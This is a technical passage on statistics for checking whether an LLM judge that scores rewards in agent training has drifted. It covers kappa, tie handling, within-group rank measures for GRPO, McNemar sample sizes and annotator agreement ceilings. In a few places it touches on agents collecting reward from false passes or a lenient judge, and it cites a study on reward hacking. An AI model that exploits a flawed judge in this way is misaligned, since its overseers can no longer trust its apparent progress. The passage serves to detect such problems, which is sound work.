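Between the first and second rows, only the agent improves. Balanced accuracy stays the same, as it should, but kappa falls. Between the second and third rows, the judge becomes useless on an unchanged set of cases, yet raw agreement does not reflect this and AC1 rises slightly. A drop in kappa is therefore a reasonable sign that the judge has got worse on a fixed set, but it is misleading on a refreshed set unless the team adjusts for the base rate.

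Balanced accuracy also has weaknesses. It gives the rare class half the weight, so with ten failures in the set, one changed verdict on a failure moves it by five points. (The next section covers how large a set has to be.) It also gives the false-pass rate and the false-fail rate equal weight. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 outputs containing 83 violations. Judge A catches 63 of them and wrongly flags 133 other outputs, while judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Balanced accuracy is higher for A (0.81 against 0.75), but raw agreement is higher for B (0.90 against 0.85), and so is kappa (0.42 against 0.38). Judge A is better for comparing violation rates between models, which is their purpose. As a source of reward, A would leave fewer violations unpunished but punish nearly twice as many acceptable outputs, and which of these does more harm depends on the task.

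### Pairs, ties and rankings

When the gold set consists of pairs shown in random order, the first response is the better one about half the time, so the base-rate problem mostly disappears. Collot and colleagues accept plain accuracy for pairs for this reason. Splitting the pairs by the source of the preferred response can still help. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes pairs involving one particular model and measures the judge separately on those where people preferred that model's response and those where they preferred the other. A team could do the same with pairs that compare a recent output of the agent with an older one, to see whether the judge is biased toward the newer style.

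Agreement also depends on how ties are counted. In *MindTailor* (2026), which compares systems for emotional support, pairs of AI judges agreed on 66% to 76% of comparisons when "tie" counted as a verdict, and on 82% to 91% when comparisons that either judge called a tie were excluded. If a judge starts calling more ties, its agreement rate can therefore fall under the first rule and rise under the second.

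Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, a study of automatic scores for translations, propose giving credit for correct ties. Among all pairs of outputs, let $C$ be the number that judge and human order the same way and $D$ the number they order oppositely. Let $T_h$ be the pairs tied only in the human scores, $T_m$ those tied only in the judge's, and $T_{hm}$ those tied in both. Their pairwise accuracy is

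$$\mathrm{acc}=\frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}.$$

The usual alternative is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. Its most common variant is

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}.$$

Suppose people score six outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One judge gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The first judge gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. The second gets six wrong because it gives different scores to the four outputs that people scored alike. Kendall's $\tau_b$ is almost the same for both judges, at 0.78 and 0.77, whereas pairwise accuracy with credit for ties is 0.93 and 0.60. If the calculation leaves out every pair that people tied, the second judge gets a perfect score.

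This accuracy measure penalizes judges whose fine-grained scores almost never tie. To correct for this, Deutsch and colleagues treat scores closer than some threshold as tied, and choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. In re-scoring, the team should choose the threshold once, before training, because changing it at each iteration could hide a decline in agreement.

Kendall's tau can also mislead when a team computes it within each group of outputs for the same task and then averages the results. If the judge gives every output in a group the same score, $\tau_b$ is undefined, and teams usually drop that group from the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few coarse buckets and found that its average correlation rose by a large margin because the hardest groups had dropped out. A judge that drifts toward giving everything the same score could therefore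 appear to improve. The log should include the number of groups in the average.

Spearman's correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the scores' ranks, so, like Kendall's tau, it depends only on their order. Pearson's correlation of the scores themselves measures how closely they follow a straight line, and a single outlier can dominate it. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, adding one outlier to noisy scores gave a Pearson correlation of 0.99, while Kendall's tau for the same scores was 0.82. All three measures stay the same if the judge adds a constant to every score.

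### Graded scores

On an ordered scale, a near miss is better than a large one. Weighted kappa takes this into account, usually by squaring the distance between the two scores:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\text{mean squared difference on the same case}}{\text{mean squared difference between randomly matched scores}}.$$

The random matching pairs the judge's score on one case with the human score on another, and so plays the part of chance.

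In *Mobile-R1*, Gu, Ai and colleagues (2025) train a phone-operating agent using GPT-4o as a judge that scores whole attempts from 0 to 4. To validate the judge, they had three people score 30 attempts, drawn from across its five score levels, without seeing its scores. The judge matched the annotators' majority score on 21 attempts (70%) and was exactly one level off on the other nine. Weighted kappa and Spearman's correlation were both 0.92, and Kendall's $\tau_b$ was 0.86.

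Ordinary kappa would have been much lower than the reported weighted kappa, so the same judge could be called mediocre or excellent depending on which statistic is used. If both sets of scores were spread evenly over the five levels, chance agreement would be 20% and ordinary kappa a little over 0.6. Under the same assumption, the mean squared difference between randomly matched scores would be 4. The actual mean squared difference is 0.3, so $\kappa_w=1-0.3/4\approx0.92$, in line with the reported value.

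The weighted figure also depends heavily on the sampling. When attempts are drawn from all five levels, randomly paired scores are often far apart, so the judge looks good by comparison. If the set held only two adjacent levels in equal numbers, and the judge still erred by one level 30% of the time, weighted kappa would be 0.4. This is another form of the base-rate problem. As an agent improves and its attempts cluster at the top of the scale, weighted kappa and the correlations on refreshed cases will tend to fall.

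None of the correlations shows whether the judge scores too high. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to write slides and interactive teaching pages, checked its reward against human ratings on 128 pages. Spearman's correlation was 0.75 and Pearson's 0.68. With both scales rescaled to 0–1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25. The paper attributes the gap to the human rater using the low end of the scale more, which may well be right, but the correlations would have been the same without the gap.

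The simplest remedy is to report the mean score gap, $\bar J-\bar h$, where $\bar J$ is the judge's average score and $\bar h$ is the humans'. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a gap of zero does not mean that the scores match. Gu and colleagues report an average distance of 0.30 levels without giving the direction of the nine errors, so their judge could be anywhere from 0.3 levels too strict to 0.3 levels too lenient on average.

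Two other measures combine correlation and offset in one figure. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases. James lists six versions, of which the important distinction here is between absolute agreement and consistency. For absolute agreement, a systematic difference between the raters counts as error. For consistency it does not, so a judge that adds 0.3 to every score loses nothing. The concordance correlation coefficient is

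$$\rho_c=\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(J,h)}{\sigma_J^2+\sigma_h^2+(\bar J-\bar h)^2},$$

where $\sigma_J$ and $\sigma_h$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. If both had been 0.25 in the *CogEvol* check, the Pearson correlation of 0.68 would correspond to a $\rho_c$ of only about 0.40.

### Matching the measure to the reward

Whether such an offset does any harm depends on what the training code does with the score. Both of these systems train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the agent makes several attempts at the same task and the code turns each reward $r_i$ into

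$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Adding a constant to every reward in the group leaves $\hat A_i$ unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a positive constant. A gap like the one between 0.54 and 0.25 would have no effect on training if it were the same for every attempt at a task. An offset that applies only to some attempts, such as the longer ones, does not cancel.

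Gu and colleagues use this argument to defend their judge. They add that the high rank correlation directly validates the ordering within groups, but it does so only in part, because their 30 attempts were chosen to span the whole scale. GRPO compares four attempts at one task, which are often much closer in quality. Likewise, the correlation in *CogEvol* is calculated across eight prompts and two models, one weak and one strong, while training compares eight attempts by one model at one prompt.

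The correlation between judge and reference scores can be much lower within prompts than overall. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted. Most of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general. The judge's top choice was the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick. Choosing by the judge's scores achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice. Landesberg studied how answers are selected, not training, but GRPO subtracts the group average in the same way.

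Ties caused part of the problem. The judge gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of pairs. It chose correctly in 67.6% of the remaining pairs, but counting ties as half correct lowered its overall accuracy to 55.2%. When the same model compared two answers directly, on a separate set of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21% to 61%. In GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a group whose scores are all tied. *CogEvol* came close to this with an early judge prompt, which gave 91% of one model's pages the maximum score for scientific correctness.

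For group-based training, then, the measure should be pairwise accuracy or $\tau_b$ within groups, together with the share of ties. The gold set therefore needs several labelled outputs for each task, because a set with one output per task contains no within-group comparisons.

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that close pairs dominate pairwise agreement, even though errors on them matter little when the goal is an overall ranking. They recommend reporting agreement separately for close and distant pairs. This is also good advice for re-scoring, since a judge that begins to misorder distant pairs has a more serious fault. But close pairs matter more in GRPO than in a ranking, because dividing by $\sigma$ enlarges small differences. Rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82 give the same $\hat A_i$ as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1.

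Many rewards add the judge's score to other terms. The slide reward in *CogEvol*, for example, is 60% judge score and 40% layout rules. A constant offset in the judge's scores still cancels here, but a change of scale does not. If the judge's scores shrank to half their former range, their order would stay the same, but the rules would have twice their former influence relative to the judge. This would show up as a narrower spread of the judge's scores within groups than before training.

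If the code converts the score to pass or fail, offsets matter again. With a threshold of 0.75, a judge that starts scoring outputs 0.1 higher will pass every output that used to score between 0.65 and 0.75, even though its ranking is unchanged. Errors far from the threshold have no effect, so the team should also compute agreement on the cases near it. This requires the stored labels to be graded, not just pass or fail.

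False passes and false fails need separate figures because a false pass rewards the agent for a failure it may learn to repeat, while a false fail withholds reward for good work. A team may deliberately accept extra false fails. For example, *CogEvol* gives zero reward to any page whose controls do not respond, however good it looks. This rule zeroed 18 of the 128 pages, including 13 that people had given some credit. The paper defends this disagreement, since partial credit would encourage the agent to produce attractive pages that don't work.

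Absolute scores matter when the team compares average reward between iterations, stops training at a target score, or uses a training method that does not subtract a group average. In these cases, the agent will appear to improve if the judge grows more lenient. The most direct check for this is the mean gap between judge and human scores.

| Use of the judge's output | Main measure | Companion measure |
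|---|---|---|
| Ranking outputs within a group | Pairwise accuracy or $\tau_b$ within groups | Share of tied pairs; number of groups with a defined $\tau_b$ |
| Ranking within a group, added to other reward terms | Correlation within groups | Spread of the judge's scores within groups |
| Picking the best of several outputs | Share of tasks where the judge picks the best output | Share of tasks with a tie for first place |
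| Choosing between two outputs | Pairwise accuracy over both orders | Tie rate |
| Pass or fail, including thresholds | Balanced accuracy | False-pass and false-fail rates; kappa on a fixed set; agreement near the threshold |
| Absolute scores | Mean score gap | Concordance or intraclass correlation for absolute agreement |

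## How many labels it takes to detect a given drop

Agreement on a gold set is an exact count for the cases in the set, but a team wants to know how often the judge would agree with human labels across all the outputs it will score in training. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. On that view, a four-point fall on 200 pairs could mean that the judge has become worse across the population, or that the 200 pairs happen to include more of the cases that the new version gets wrong. How well a team can distinguish between these explanations depends on how many cases it has labelled and how many of the judge's verdicts have changed.

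### False alarms and missed drops

The significance level of a test, usually 5%, is the chance that it indicates a change when the judge's agreement in the population has stayed the same. Power is the chance that the test indicates a change when agreement has dropped by a given amount, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest detectable drop is the one at which power reaches that target. The test still detects a drop 70% as large about half the time.

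*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) simulated a comparison between two models that differ in accuracy by two points and are both right or both wrong on 90% of test items. With 500 items, power was only about 25%, and the differences that reached significance overstated the true one by a factor of 1.9 on average, because only an unusually large difference passes the threshold in a small sample. With 2,000 items, power rose to nearly 80% and the factor fell to 1.1. Most of the human-labelled sets described so far hold fewer than 300 cases, too few to track a drop of two or three points.

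### Lost and gained cases

A fixed gold set lets a team compare two versions of the judge, $J_0$ and $J_t$, on the same cases. Call a case lost if $J_0$ matched the human label and $J_t$ does not, and gained if it is the other way round. With $\ell$ lost cases and $g$ gained ones, the observed drop is

$$A_0-A_t=\frac{\ell-g}{n}.$$

Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. If agreement in the population has not changed, a case whose result changed is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so $\ell$ behaves like the number of heads in $\ell+g$ coin tosses. McNemar's test checks whether the split is more uneven than coin tosses would plausibly produce. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives an exact version, which uses the binomial probabilities, and an approximate one for larger counts:

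$$z=\frac{\ell-g}{\sqrt{\ell+g}}.$$

At the 5% level, the approximate test reports a change if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The required number of cases follows from the same counts. Let $d$ be the true drop and $f$ the share of cases in the population whose result changes. Score each case +1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 otherwise, so that the average score over the set is the observed drop. A single score has mean $d$, and its square has mean $f$, so its variance is $f-d^2$. The observed drop therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(f-d^2)/n}$, or $\sqrt{f/n}$ if there is no true drop. The test reports a fall when the observed drop exceeds $z_\alpha\sqrt{f/n}$, with $z_\alpha=1.96$. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true drop has to lie above the threshold by $z_\beta=0.84$ standard deviations:

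$$d=z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}+z_\beta\sqrt{\frac{f-d^2}{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{f}+z_\beta\sqrt{f-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

The table lists the results for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Share of cases that change ($f$) | 2-point drop | 3-point drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 979 | 434 | 155 | impossible |
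| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 312 | 77 |
| 20% | 3,923 | 1,742 | 626 | 155 |
| 30% | 5,885 | 2,614 | 940 | 234 |

Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, and doubling $f$ roughly doubles it. The entry for a two-point drop at 10% matches a simulation by Card and colleagues, in which 2,000 items gave nearly 80% power. Other versions of the formula give slightly different counts. For a five-point drop at 10%, Miller's formula gives 307 cases instead of 312, and the simpler approximation in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives 314. That paper's audit of video question-answering methods also shows why $f$ matters when reading results. One method's 3.0-point gain was better evidence than another's 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the first method had changed far fewer answers.

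A team that only wants to detect falls can use a one-sided test, with $z_\alpha=1.645$. This lowers the number of cases needed from 312 to 246, but the team has to choose the one-sided test before seeing any results.

### Measuring the flip rate before labelling

If the judge can give only two verdicts, such as pass and fail, a team can estimate $f$ without any human labels. One of the two verdicts always matches the label, so when two versions of the judge disagree on a case, exactly one of them is right and the case is lost or gained. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Therefore, $f$ is the flip rate between the two versions.

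To choose the size of a gold set, the team can run two versions of the judge on a few hundred unlabelled outputs, count how often the verdicts differ and look up the number of labels in the table. With 500 outputs and a flip rate $f$ of 10%, the estimate of $f$ has a standard error of 1.3 points. Agreement with the human labels can't fall by more than the flip rate, so if the two versions differ on 3% of the outputs, agreement across all the outputs tested has fallen by at most three points. Errors in the human labels don't change $f$, because they only turn losses into gains and gains into losses, but they make the drop look smaller, which the next section covers.

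The identity does not hold if the judge can call a tie. A judge that moves from "tie" to the wrong response has flipped, but it may have been wrong both times. The flip rate is then an upper limit on $f$, so a set sized from the flip rate may be larger than necessary but will not be too small.

The harder problem is that $J_t$ does not exist yet when the team plans the set. A short trial run can supply an early version of it. Published figures give a rough range:

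- **Reruns of one version.** In a pilot on 50 prompts, Ayyagari measured a flip rate of 6.4% between runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An unchanged judge can therefore use up much of a 10% allowance by itself.
- **Updates of one model.** When Zhang and Yang selected the top 30% of research proposals by the judge's score, the three version changes they studied replaced 37%, 39% and 59% of the selection. If 37% of the selection is replaced, 11% of all proposals drop out and another 11% come in. A pass-or-fail rule with the same cut would have a flip rate of about 22%, and the other two changes correspond to 23% and 35%.
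- **Different models.** *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) had four models judge the same items. The closest two, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku, gave different verdicts on 12.5% of them. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini Flash differed on 37%.

A flip rate measured on one sample should be about the same on a gold set drawn the same way. Card and colleagues compared 144 question-answering models on two samples of one benchmark. They measured how often each pair of models got the same result, and the rates on the two samples had a correlation of 0.99.

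If the first guess at $f$ is wrong, the team can enlarge the set later. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026) studied this for a clinical trial on childhood glaucoma in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*. Partway through such a trial, researchers count the patients for whom one treatment worked and the other did not, without looking at which treatment did better, and then recalculate how many patients they need. Schepers and colleagues prove that this does not raise the rate of false alarms, and in their simulations power stayed between 83% and 86%. The flip rate is the same kind of blind count, so a team can enlarge its set after seeing how many verdicts changed, but not after seeing how many of those changes were losses. Card and colleagues warn that a team that keeps adding cases until the result is significant will always get a significant result eventually.

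### Why separate samples need more labels

A team might instead label a new sample of outputs at each iteration and compare the agreement rates. Each sample then has its own mix of easy and hard cases, and these differences no longer cancel. For agreement rates $p_0$ and $p_t$ with average $\bar p$, the number of cases needed in each sample is

$$n=\frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_t(1-p_t)}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

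To detect a fall from 80% to 75% using a separate sample for each version of the judge, the team needs 1,094 cases per sample, or 2,188 labels in total. A fixed set needs 312 labels at a flip rate of 10% and 626 at 20%. If the two versions' errors were completely unrelated, the flip rate would be 35% and a fixed set would need about 1,097 labels. This is still about half as many, because the team uses each label twice.

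Card and colleagues report a similar contrast for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 8,862 test questions. They estimate that the smallest detectable gain over the best model at the time was 0.56 points with a paired test and 1.18 points with an unpaired one.

Small separate samples can reliably detect only large drops in agreement. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026), a person labelled 20 new pairs from each of four training iterations and agreed with the judge on 62 of the 80. The paper suggests that agreement fell over training because the coach's candidate replies became more alike in quality. That explanation is plausible, but with 20 pairs per iteration and agreement near 78%, a comparison of two iterations has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if it is about 37 percentage points or larger.

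### Testing the 200 pairs

In the earlier example, a judge's agreement fell from 164 to 156 out of 200 pairs. If the judge lost eight pairs and gained none, the exact p-value is the probability that eight coin tosses all land the same way, which is $2\times(1/2)^8=0.008$. This is well below 0.05, so the drop is statistically significant. If the judge lost twenty pairs and gained twelve, $z=8/\sqrt{32}=1.41$ and the exact p-value is 0.22, so chance could easily produce the same four-point fall.

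With a flip rate of 16% and 200 pairs, the team has only a 29% chance of detecting a true four-point drop, so a p-value of 0.22 does not show that the judge is unchanged. At 80% power, the smallest drop they could detect is 7.9 points, and detecting a four-point drop would take 783 pairs. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of plausible changes, which runs from a rise of 1.7 points to a fall of 9.6 for the twenty-to-twelve split, and from a fall of 0.9 points to a fall of 7.0 for the eight-to-nothing split.

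A finding of no change is much stronger evidence when the set is large. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compared a judge before and after training on 6,433 pairs that both versions could decide, and both versions chose the human-preferred argument about equally often. A set of that size had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 1.1 points if the flip rate was 10%, or 1.6 points if it was 20%.

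These calculations apply to a single comparison chosen in advance. A team that tests at every iteration risks a false alarm each time and needs to correct for that separately.

### Exact tests and intervals for small sets

The approximate version of McNemar's test needs a minimum number of changed cases, whatever the size of the set, and *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) puts that minimum at 25. Below that, the exact test is safer, but it cannot reach significance at the 5% level with five or fewer changed cases, because even a five-to-nothing split has a p-value of 0.0625. With a flip rate of 2%, a set of 200 would have about four changed cases, so the exact test usually could not produce a significant result.

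Moderate imbalances also take many changed cases to detect. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models treat groups of people differently, calculates that an exact test needs about 30 changed cases to detect a three-to-one split with 80% power. After this calculation, the protocol raised the number of pairs in its refusal test from 30 to 50, but 60% of those pairs would still have to change for the test to reach that power.

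The exact test's real false-alarm rate is also usually below the nominal 5%, because the possible splits are whole numbers, and this reduces its power. A variant called mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split. If seven of eight changed cases are losses, the exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. According to *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019), mid-p no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate below 5%, but on average its rate is closer to 5%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many methods on sets of up to 100 cases and recommends mid-p for paired yes-or-no results.

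Researchers disagree about which confidence intervals to use. Miller recommends the standard ones based on the normal distribution and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the existing cases, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept normal intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small ones. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did badly.

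For paired results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but Arawjo found that an older formula by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster. It adds one to the number of losses, one to the number of gains and two to $n$, then applies the normal formula. The intervals for the 200 pairs above use it. None of the bootstrap methods Arawjo tried on paired yes-or-no data reached 95% coverage, even with 100 cases. One reason is that when the data contain no gains, as in the eight-to-nothing split, no bootstrap sample can contain one either, so the method gives a rise in agreement zero probability.

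For the larger sets in the table, the choice of interval matters much less than the number of cases.

### An interval for kappa

Kappa is less precise than raw agreement because its formula divides by $1-p_e$, where $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If $p_e$ is treated as a known number, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\kappa)\approx\frac{\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/n}}{1-p_e}.$$

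With raw agreement $p_o=0.8$, chance agreement $p_e=0.5$ and 200 cases, kappa is 0.60 and its standard error is $0.028/0.5=0.057$. The 95% interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.71.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) checked a judge on 200 comparisons sampled from across a training run. The judge agreed with one annotator on 75.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.451. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 0.55, which gives kappa a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.58. The two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.527, which is inside that interval. The judge may well agree with people less than they agree with each other, but 200 comparisons are too few to tell.

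Two such intervals are a poor way to compare two versions of the judge on a fixed set, because they don't account for both versions having scored the same cases. If half the labels are passes, chance agreement is 0.5 whatever the judge does, so $\kappa=2p_o-1$. A five-point drop in raw agreement is then a drop of 0.10 in kappa, and McNemar's test and the table can be used directly instead.

If the labels are unbalanced, the team can adapt a method that Bowyer and colleagues use for the F1 score, which, like kappa, depends on several counts at once. Each case falls into one of eight cells, depending on the two versions' verdicts and the human label. The team adds one to each cell's count and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. It then draws thousands of sets of cell probabilities from that distribution and calculates the change in kappa for each. The middle 95%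 of these values form the interval.

### Cases that share a task

All the formulas so far assume that the cases are independent. Gold sets for group-based training violate this assumption because they need several outputs per task, and four outputs make six pairs. If an update makes the judge misread one task, the judge may get all six pairs wrong.

Miller found that allowing for shared passages in DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, made the standard error of a model's score about three times as large. The questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error was 1.9 times as large for MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, but only 1.1 times as large for RACE-H, another reading test.

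In a paired comparison, only the changes have to be independent. It does no harm if a task is hard for both versions of the judge, because that cancels. Let $D_{ic}$ be the score of case $i$ in task $c$, again +1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar D$ be the average. Miller's clustered standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (D_{ic}-\bar D)\Big)^2}.$$

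The inner sum adds up the changes within each task before squaring, so losses in the same task raise the standard error more than losses spread across tasks. Suppose the 200 pairs come from 25 tasks with eight pairs each, and all eight losses are in one task. Without clustering, the standard error is 1.4 points and the four-point drop looks very convincing. With clustering, it is 3.9 points, barely less than the drop itself. The team has evidence that the judge went wrong on one task, but little evidence of a wider decline.

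The required number of cases is the number from the table multiplied by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of cases per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between changes in the same task. With six pairs per task and $\rho=0.2$, the design effect is 2, so the requirement rises from 312 pairs to 624, drawn from 104 tasks. At that correlation, pairs from a single task can never provide more information than five independent pairs, however many are labelled. Labelling more tasks therefore helps more than labelling more pairs per task. The clustered formula also needs a fair number of tasks, since Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow in small samples.

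Unequal sampling weights also reduce the information in a set. A common approximation for the equivalent number of equally weighted cases is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. In the earlier example with 100 cases of weight 5 and 100 of weight 95, this gives about 110 instead of 200. The later judge in that example started agreeing with the human labels on ten light cases and stopped agreeing on five heavy ones. McNemar's test on the raw counts would point towards an improvement, although weighted agreement fell by about four points. Among the heavy cases alone, all five changes were losses, which falls just short of significance.

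For sets with both clusters and weights, simulation may be easier than a formula. Card and colleagues recommend inventing a plausible population, drawing thousands of data sets from it, running the planned test on each, and taking the share of significant results as the power.

### The cost of testing subgroups

If a team wants to know which kind of case the judge has become worse at, the numbers in the table apply to each kind separately. To detect a five-point rise in the false-pass rate at a flip rate of 10%, a team needs 312 failed attempts. If only 5% of the agent's attempts fail, a random sample would need about 6,200 attempts to include 312 failures, whereas a stratified sample can draw the failures directly.

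Testing many subgroups also increases the number of false alarms. With six kinds of task and a 5% significance level for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. At a flip rate of 20%, detecting a five-point drop then takes 966 cases in each of the six groups, or about 5,800 in total, compared with 626 for one test on the whole set.

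Subgroup tests can still be the better choice when the drop is concentrated in one kind of task. Suppose a set has 630 cases divided equally among ten kinds of task, and the judge's agreement with the human labels falls by 30 points on one kind. Overall agreement then falls by three points, and at a flip rate of 20% the overall test has a 39% chance of detecting it. The affected group has 63 cases, and its own test needs only 56 for 80% power after the correction for ten tests, even at a flip rate of 40%. The overall test is better at finding small drops that affect every kind of task.

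To avoid underpowered subgroup tests, *Qistas* follows a fixed rule of running significance tests only on data pooled across domains. It reports confidence intervals but no tests for single domains, which have 30 to 40 pairs each, and its software marks anything below 25 pairs as an insufficient sample. A team could apply the same rule to re-scoring by choosing in advance the few kinds of task it most wants to protect and labelling enough cases of each.

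### Averaging several verdicts

Some flips between two versions come from the judge's own randomness, and the team can reduce these without buying labels. Let $r$ be the flip rate between two runs of the same version, averaged over the two versions. Miller separates the variance that comes from real differences between cases from the variance that comes from random answers. For a paired comparison, this means that averaging $K$ runs of each version lowers the $f$ in the sample-size formula to

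$$f_K=f-r\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

If $f$ is 10% and $r$ is 5%, five runs lower $f_K$ to 6%, and the number of labels needed to detect a five-point drop falls from 312 to 186. If $f$ is 20% instead, five runs reduce the number of labels only from 626 to 500. Extra runs help most when randomness causes most of the flips. They can't remove flips that reflect a real difference between the versions, so even with unlimited runs the team would still need 155 labels in the first case.

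Miller's example shows a larger benefit. With 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. But the example assumes that two runs of the same model get different results on a third of the questions, which is far more variation than most of the judges described earlier show.

When a judge's score on a case is averaged over several runs, it can be a fraction such as 0.6, so McNemar's test no longer applies. The team instead takes the difference between the two versions' averages on each case and divides the standard deviation of these differences by $\sqrt n$ to get the standard error. The same calculation works for pairs that count as half right.

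Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for averaging over repeated runs. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. The total variance is then the same as for a single run at the normal temperature, and further runs can no longer reduce it.

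## The limit that annotator disagreement puts on agreement

A judge cannot match every label in a gold set if the annotators disagree. On a case where 60% of annotators would say "pass" and 40% "fail", the stored label depends on who happened to label it, and no judge can predict that. The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement any judge could reach with such labels. A team needs to know this ceiling to tell whether a judge with 82% agreement has room to improve. The label errors behind the ceiling also make a real drop in the judge's accuracy look smaller than it is.

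### The ceiling for two-way labels

Suppose that a large pool of annotators could label each case as pass or fail, and that the gold set stores the label of one annotator picked at random. For case $i$, let $m_i$ be the share of the pool that would give the more common label, so $m_i$ lies between one half and 1. The best possible judge gives the more common label every time and matches the stored label with probability $m_i$. Its agreement over the whole set is the ceiling,

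$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i .$$

Nobody observes $m_i$ directly, but a team can measure how often two annotators agree. Two people picked at random both give the more common label with probability $m_i^2$ and both give the other one with probability $(1-m_i)^2$. Their rate of agreement is

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i^2+(1-m_i)^2\right].$$

Here $A$ without a subscript is the agreement between two people, while $A_t$ is still the agreement between the judge and the labels.

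The value of $A$ confines $C$ to a range. On any single case, $m_i$ exceeds $m_i^2+(1-m_i)^2$ by $(1-m_i)(2m_i-1)$, which is never negative, so $C$ is at least $A$. For the upper limit, write $a_i$ for the agreement between two people on case $i$ and solve for $m_i$, which gives $m_i=\left(1+\sqrt{2a_i-1}\right)/2$. This curve is concave, so the average of the $m_i$ cannot exceed the curve's value at the average of the $a_i$. Therefore

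$$A\;\le\;C\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling is lowest when disagreement is concentrated, so that annotators are either unanimous or split 50 to 50 on each case. If $A=0.65$, 30% of cases are then unanimous and 70% are split 50 to 50. The best judge matches the stored label on all of the unanimous cases and half of the others, or 65% overall. The ceiling is highest when every case has the same split. For $A=0.65$ that split is 77 to 23, so a judge that always gives the more common label matches 77% of the stored labels. If $A=0.81$, the ceiling ranges from 0.81 (62% of cases unanimous and 38% split 50 to 50) to 0.89 (an 89-to-11 split on every case).

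In the earlier example, a second person matched the stored labels on 170 of 200 pairs. The ceiling for those pairs is therefore between 170 and 184 matches. The judge originally matched 164, so it could have gained between 6 and 20 more.

The label error rate, $e = 1-C$, is the chance that one person's label differs from the label a large panel would settle on. Annotators who agree 65% of the time have an error rate between 23% and 35%.

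With $K$ possible labels, the lower limit on the ceiling is still $A$ and the upper limit becomes $\left(1+\sqrt{(K-1)(KA-1)}\right)/K$. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) lists an agreement of 0.66 among experts who compared chatbot conversations using three labels, so the ceiling is between 0.66 and 0.80.

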